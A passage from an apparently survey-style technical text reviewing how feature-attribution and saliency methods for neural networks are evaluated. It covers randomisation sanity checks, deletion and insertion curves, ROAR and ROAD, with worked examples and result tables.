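Methods fail in different ways. SmoothGrad is always continuous, and for *x*² it gives 2*x*, so it fails only at zero. Integrated Gradients can fail for many people. For *f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²) with a baseline of 0, its score is *f*(*x*) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at *x* = 2 who wants to lower the output and can move by up to 1 should move right, but the negative score points left, towards the peak. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest input with the desired outcome, always provide recourse, but they can change abruptly between similar inputs. If the model rejects everyone inside a circle, two people on opposite sides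 of its centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

Van Erven's repeated attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more concrete example. A model accepts a profile picture only if the person's average brightness differs enough from the background's, and its output is the square of that difference. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave all pixels the same barely visible negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive score. None of these maps showed how to get the picture accepted, since brightening or darkening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast, while darkening only the background would have worked.

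For recourse, it is clearly better to give up stability, as Fokkema and colleagues also conclude. Jumping from "move left" to "move right" at the midpoint is correct when both work equally well there. The fault lies in asking for a single direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the whole set of useful directions, which can change gradually even where a single best direction can't. They also prove that recourse and stability are compatible when the accepted inputs form a convex region, because the nearest accepted input is then always unique. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks do.

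Caraker and colleagues study whether feature rankings stay stable under retraining. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking must then change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or declare a tie. They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive about every pair of features, and they checked the proof by computer.

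A survey of 77 public datasets found that 68% had feature rankings that were unstable under retraining. The instability is a serious problem for anyone who retrains a credit model and reports "the main reason" for refusals, or who uses rankings to learn which factors matter in the world. It doesn't make the attribution wrong for a particular trained model, because the original and retrained models do rely on different features. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and accepting ties.

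### Explanations of simple and complex models

Later theoretical work has tried to determine which models attributions can explain. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) represent what the user already knows as a class of possible models. Seeing the prediction at *x* rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation rules out more. They call an explanation informative if it also narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs. This is a weak requirement, because even a small restriction is enough if it has a positive chance of showing up in the sample.

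Many popular methods fail to clear it when nothing limits how complex the model can be. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative when the class is simple enough:

| Method | Uninformative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
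| SHAP (data average) | trees of any depth | trees with a maximum depth |

For gradients, the reason is that adding wiggles to a straight line can give it any slope at *x*, even when the wiggles are too small to matter for any prediction. The slope at *x* then no longer carries information about the original line. To prevent this, it is not enough to limit the gradient's size. The gradient must also change slowly enough that its value at *x* is informative about the neighbourhood.

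SHAP depends on the model's outputs over a much larger part of the input space, but it can still fail. When SHAP averages over the data, the scores at *x* depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other inputs using tiny regions that avoid these shared values, so it can make any predictions on the sample and still have the required SHAP scores. This holds even for additive models built from deep trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. For example, a reader who knows that income contributed +2 at exactly $41,300 can't infer its contribution at $41,400 if the model can jump anywhere in between.

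Correlated data causes further problems for SHAP. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so all real inputs lie on a diagonal line. SHAP also runs the model on inputs off this line, so two models can agree on every real input and still have different SHAP scores. The scores become uninformative even for a simple class of grid-shaped functions.

These results cover gradients and counterfactual explanations as well as SHAP, filling a gap that Bilodeau and colleagues left. The results also apply when the user receives any finite number of explanations instead of one. But they concern tabular data and model classes of unlimited complexity, while a trained network has a fixed size. In principle that size limits the network's complexity, though for a large network the limit may be far too loose to help. The positive results are also modest, since "informative" means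 only that the user learns something, however little.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplying an explanation with evidence of how stable it is. A gradient that stays nearly the same throughout a known region around *x* supports conclusions about that region, even if the model is complicated elsewhere. Establishing that stability requires a separate step, either analysing the network or running it on many nearby inputs.

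## Tests that randomise the network

Proofs about attribution scores cover whole classes of models, but someone looking at one heatmap also wants to know whether it depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that takes little compute, which is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones, compute the map again and see whether it changes. Much of the debate about attribution in 2021 and 2022 concerned this test.

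Some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Someone who knows that a photograph shows a bird, and sees the bird's outline highlighted, can easily mistake the outline for the network's reason.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues began at the output layer and worked towards the input, comparing the new map with the original after each step. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone. They ran the tests on small networks as well, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

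The second test shuffles the training labels and trains the same architecture from scratch. The small networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If the map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The team measured similarity in four ways: the rank correlation between the signed scores, the rank correlation between their absolute values, SSIM (an index of how well local patterns in two images match), and a comparison of edge directions.

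Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's maps kept an SSIM about as high as those of Guided Backpropagation, so its pass depends on the other evidence. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the code for Guided Backpropagation that kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomised, when they should have changed. The correct maps still barely depend on the later layers, so the main finding holds.

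Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. A picture with four black pixels (value 0) and four white ones (value 1) shows how both can happen. Suppose gradient times input gives these scores:

| Network | Four black pixels | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
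|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0 each | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Random | 0 each | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0 with the signs and 1 without them, because the rows are then identical. Multiplying by the input produces the white shape whatever the gradient is, and only the signs depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Their reply is a fair defence of the attribution values, but not of a heatmap that shows only the size of those values.

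Even a plain gradient from an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the gradient map.

### Why some backward rules ignore the last layers

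Sixt and colleagues tested more methods that replace the ordinary backward pass with a different rule. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, most of these methods, including several versions of LRP, gave explanations that did not depend on the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods that passed the test.

The clearest case is a common LRP rule, called z⁺, that passes down only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit hands 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and one of "dog" starts with all of it on the second:

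| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three layers the two explanations are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every starting vector onto the same line. The last layer determines whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog", but it can then only rescale the map or flip its sign, and software removes the scale when it draws the map.

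This happens in real networks too. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same photograph. When the researchers compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, the SSIM was very close to 1 for the failing methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. They also fed two unrelated random vectors into the backward pass, and under nearly all the failing rules the vectors ended up pointing in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.99).

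DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed as well. The LRP rule that equals gradient times input also avoids the problem, since its matrices contain negative entries. A popular compromise uses that rule for the final dense layers and a mostly positive rule for the layers below them. On VGG-16, the last layers could then brighten or dim regions of the map, but the fine detail within each region stayed the same.

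Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It applies a ReLU to the backpropagated signal, so it is not a matrix product. Earlier theoretical work by Nie and colleagues had found that it tends to reconstruct the input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that modified backpropagation rules display the input information used in a decision instead of scoring the inputs. If so, the maps may still be useful, but they are not attributions in the usual sense.

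Sixt and colleagues also suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. It is easy to blame the network for an odd map, and most images in the standard datasets contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

### Results that depend on the task and the network

Single-object images are also a problem for the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. A trained network should therefore attend to it, and a random network may respond to it too, so their maps could be similar and both be right. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

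They designed tasks in which a correct map has to differ from a random network's map. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit. In the third, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from one group of classes determined the label, and a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

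Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test. In the example of the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's maps focused on the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between any methods.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye, but it does show that the 2018 results partly reflect the choice of images. It doesn't completely answer the criticism of Guided Backpropagation, because they compared a trained network with a fully randomised one, and a method that depends only on the lower layers can pass that test. All their observations are compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers.

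Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomised Inception and a BERT language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. On images, Integrated Gradients kept the outline of the object, and leaving out the final multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM. On text, the scores changed thoroughly with or without the multiplication, and the median cosine similarity was near zero. A word's vector has no visible shape, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel when the software adds them up for each word. This explanation is convincing, although the averages come from only ten examples. An easy check is to draw the map with and without the multiplication and see how much of the picture disappears.

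For object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, the network mattered more than the method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored how much the maps of three detectors changed, using a checklist of visible features and 15 sampled detections:

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
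|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs. The method only modifies gradients at ReLUs, so here it reduces to the plain gradient. The randomised Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even as the pattern moved across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three, but the scores only show that its maps change more when the network is randomised.

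### Noise and the layers left in place

Binder and colleagues began with two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. In the randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. But when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods. Five of the six authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, though anyone can check their objections.

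One objection is that noise gets the best marks. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, so the factor is about 0.5. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each map leaves the covariance alone but doubles the variances, and the factor drops to 0.25. The maps now seem more sensitive to the network, though the noise says nothing about it. Rank correlation and squared error have the same weakness. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration shows how far this goes, since comparing a gradient map with random noise gave almost exactly zero on all four measures. A "method" that ignored the network and printed noise would therefore get a perfect score.

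The other objection is that randomising from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake can't affect the output whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay important, so the brightest regions of the map will usually stay bright. Suppose 100 units have activations at least ten times as large as those of 500 others. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when random weights give the 100 units a positive total contribution, the other 500 match it at most about 7% of the time.

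Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a correct attribution map would also have stayed the same.

They accept that a changed model should get a changed explanation, but they want researchers to use the result only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, never to rank methods that pass. This advice is sound, but the z⁺ rule still has a problem because it also fails the comparison of "cat" with "dog", which involves no randomisation.

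Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient methods then scored worse, consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging can remove seems to explain only a small part of the original differences.

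Their second version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise after all the weights become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

An increase from 2 to 2.5, for example, scores 0.25. No method was best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The measure avoids rewarding noise for being uncorrelated, but it misses changes in where the scores are, because a histogram does not record their positions. If randomisation moved every score from the cat to the dog, the result would be zero.

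### What a pass or a failure establishes

Failing a randomisation test counts against a method only if the network's output changed and a faithful map would have to change too. If both are true, the map can't be used to debug the network or find out what the network learned from its data. It may still be useful for narrower purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and no competing object is present, so a map that doesn't depend on the last layers may do little harm.

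Researchers also need to check that the test result is not an artefact of the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps of its SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the top tenth of patches in an image transformer's built-in maps overlapped by only 0.109 after randomisation, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, although the maps kept a cosine similarity of 0.963. The cosine similarity alone would suggest a clear failure, but it is high mainly because smooth maps without negative values always resemble one another on this measure.

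*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the heatmaps. This comparison can distinguish a trained network from a random one even when their heatmaps look alike. It is useful for studying a method, but a user who sees only the heatmap still can't tell the two networks apart.

Passing the test shows much less than some papers have taken it to show. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) presented a pass as evidence for its new maps, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. But suppose a program computes the gradient map and then moves every score to a different pixel, using the same rearrangement each time. Although the resulting map always points to the wrong pixels, it passes because it depends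 on every weight that the gradient depends on.

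## Tests that remove the highlighted features

An attribution map with every score on the wrong pixel can pass a randomisation test, but it should fail a test that deletes the pixels it highlights. If a network relies on those pixels, its output should drop without them. Most numerical comparisons of attribution methods use this idea. However, deleting pixels also changes the input in other ways that can affect the output.

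### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the test together with RISE. Their deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones. It records the probability of the predicted class after each step and takes the area under the curve. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

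Suppose an image has four patches and two maps rank them differently. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the whole image and 0.1 when every patch is gone:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Each step removes a quarter of the image, so it adds a quarter of the average of the probabilities before and after the removal. The first step for map A adds ¼ × (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15. Map A gets the better score because it ranks the most important patch first.

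The test's main attraction was that it required no human judgement. If a network recognises cars partly by the road under them, the test does not penalise a map for highlighting the road.

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, RISE had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding grey square. It also had the best insertion score. But RISE computes its maps by blacking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.

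Petsiuk and colleagues knew that the replacement pixels could introduce false evidence. For example, if the software restores an oval region on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon. Starting the insertion test from a blurred image reduces this problem. For the deletion test they kept a constant value, because a good classifier can usually infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

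*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion test and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion test. It gives this as the reason RISE leads on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. It presents deletion as the preferable test because the altered images start out close to the real one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two related measures. If *f* is the probability of the predicted class and *r* is the set of highlighted words, they are

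comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "tedious". Without that word, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. With only that word, it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depends on the highlighted words. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, which means the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same prediction.

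ERASER also includes seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. An explanation's agreement with those marks measures its plausibility, while the two formulas are meant to measure its faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they did not favour any single measure.

### Remove and Retrain

The main objection to all these tests is that the output may drop because the removed features mattered or because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A network may misclassify a photograph full of grey pixels whichever pixels were replaced.

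Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

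Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

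An initial experiment compared removing features with and without retraining the model. It used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked them in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless features were gone.

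They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods and control rankings on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. On ImageNet, the results after removing 90% of the pixels included these:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
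| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4% |

The three standard methods did no better than random rankings, and on ImageNet they did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not help either. The two successful methods also use noisy copies, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

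Some of the poor results come from how the test ranks pixels. With signed scores, a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks last, so the test removes it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the standard methods' scores, which removes the signs, those methods did slightly better than random. This gain is too small to explain the large lead of the two successful methods.

ROAR is good evidence about which pixels contain information that a network could use, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the retrained networks are not the network that the maps explain. Suppose a hospital tag appears in the left and right corners of an X-ray and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left tag, but after its removal a new network can learn to use the one on the right, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues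 acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect until all of them are removed, so they recommend testing several levels of removal.

### Training a model on incomplete text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing words clearly causes the drop, but the size of the drop depends partly on factors unrelated to what the model learned.

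Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To remove a word, the software replaces it with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. The model's output for the mask therefore depends heavily on its state before that training and on chance factors such as the random seed. Every importance score compares the model's output for a word with this arbitrary output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

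Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. On one dataset, it also lowered the best comprehensiveness score that random search could find by 24 points, which means that much of the earlier score arose because the model had not been trained on incomplete texts.

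The remedy is sensible for someone about to train a model, but it does not help with a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the set of words with the best score. Their most successful method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets, repeatedly tries a small change to each, and keeps the change if the score improves. They gave each method a budget of typically 1,000 passes through the model. The table shows results for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, in percentage points:

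| Method | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, retrained model | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search, by up to 17 points on one dataset. LIME lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, but random search is a stronger baseline than a random ranking because it tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the test itself. Both search methods optimise the score directly, so their success is only as meaningful as the score.

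The negative values in the table mean that the model was more confident about a fragment than about the whole text. These values are a reason for caution, because a search can find such fragments even if they don't reflect how the model handled the full text.

### The shape of the missing region

Retraining can also make a good attribution method score badly. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and the method highlights the object. After the test replaces the object with a grey patch, a new network trained on the altered pictures can use the patch's position to get the answer. Accuracy then stays high, which lowers the method's score.

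In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the mask alone can reveal the class of a real image. They trained a network on black-and-white masks marking the pixels that an attribution method had selected in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

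They describe the leak with a formula from information theory. Let *x′* be the altered image, *C* the class and *M* the mask, and let *I* measure how much information two things share:

*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*x′*; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x′*)

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is obvious, so the last term is close to zero and the information in the mask's shape affects the result in full.

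Their procedure, ROAD (Remove and Debias), therefore makes the removed region harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5 before the noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all the missing values together.

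Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores removed first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest scores removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, highest scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
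| With or without retraining, lowest scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the test filled in removed features with a constant colour, a method's rank with the highest-scoring features removed first did not predict its rank with the lowest-scoring removed first. The two rankings mostly agreed under the new filling, and retraining hardly changed them, so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

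Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad came first under ROAD, followed by the unaveraged version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. This is nearly the reverse of Hooker and colleagues' result on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but the reversal makes it hard to treat either ranking as settled. Agreement between versions of a test makes the result more reliable but does not show that the test measures faithfulness.

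### Blurred maps and blocks of pixels

Blurry maps score better on both ROAR and ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an early sign of this. It introduced a method called InputIBA and tested it with ROAR on CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better. The researchers suspected this was because those two methods produce smooth maps, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed InputIBA's maps.

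Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this on three image datasets. They blurred finished attribution maps or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. Neither operation uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78. Replacing the scores improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons and the ROAD result in 76.

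The likely reason is that a compact region is harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, though neither choice depended on the network. This effect may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well in the original study, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

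A better score after blurring can reflect a real improvement in the map. Smoothing can improve a noisy estimate without adding information, as averaging repeated measurements does, and a network may rely on whole regions. But the test cannot distinguish such an improvement from a better score that comes only from removing compact regions. Song and colleagues suggest reporting how blurry each map is along with its score.

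Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. If either of two pixels is enough to distinguish two classes, accuracy falls only when both are gone, so a map that ranks the more distinctive pixel first gets the same score as one that ranks it second. They instead shift the whole image slightly against the attribution, use an image-generating model to make the image look realistic, and then retrain. This removes features gradually, but the test result also depends on the generating model.

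### Choosing the replacement can choose the winner

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the more basic objection that a removal test is itself an attribution method. The test changes some features and treats the effect on the output as their importance. Another method's score on the test therefore measures how similar that method is to the test.

They demonstrated this with three methods on a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores a phrase by padding out the words around it. Higher scores are better:

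| Change made by the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pad out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the removal test that most resembles it. Researchers who introduce a method can therefore choose a test that favours it, perhaps without noticing. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to rank methods.

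They describe two other traps. One is to treat human explanations as the right answer. They trained a model to answer questions about a passage and then deleted the questions, and it gave the same answer 64% of the time. A person would need the question, but a faithful explanation of this model might give it little weight. The other trap is to call a method unreliable because similar inputs get different attributions, when the model itself may have processed them differently. They built a model that first selects some words from a review and then classifies the review from those words alone. By replacing 10% of the words with near-synonyms, they made it select entirely different words for 32% of the reviews without changing its prediction.

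A study of breast MRI scans from September 2026 shows how much the replacement can matter in medicine. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a vision transformer to sort scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven kinds of saliency map and removed patches in four ways. The first three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer's attention step skip the patch. Some of the deletion scores were as follows, with lower scores better:

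| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods look clearly better than a random order when the test uses attention masking, but only about as good as a random order when it uses black patches. A hospital that ran only the black-patch test might discard maps that do well under attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because their black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and so probably disrupted the network regardless of what they covered.

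Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places whichever replacement is used for the removed features. This is more informative than the changes in ranking between replacements, which the study emphasises. The two methods do swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the swap is little evidence of which is better.

Some methods also have an advantage because, unlike plain attention maps, they explain a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Gradient Attention Rollout's score rose to 0.409, about the same as plain attention's. A fair comparison therefore has to separate class-specific maps from the others. The study covers one dataset and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly,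 so the methods may rank differently elsewhere.

### No agreed test

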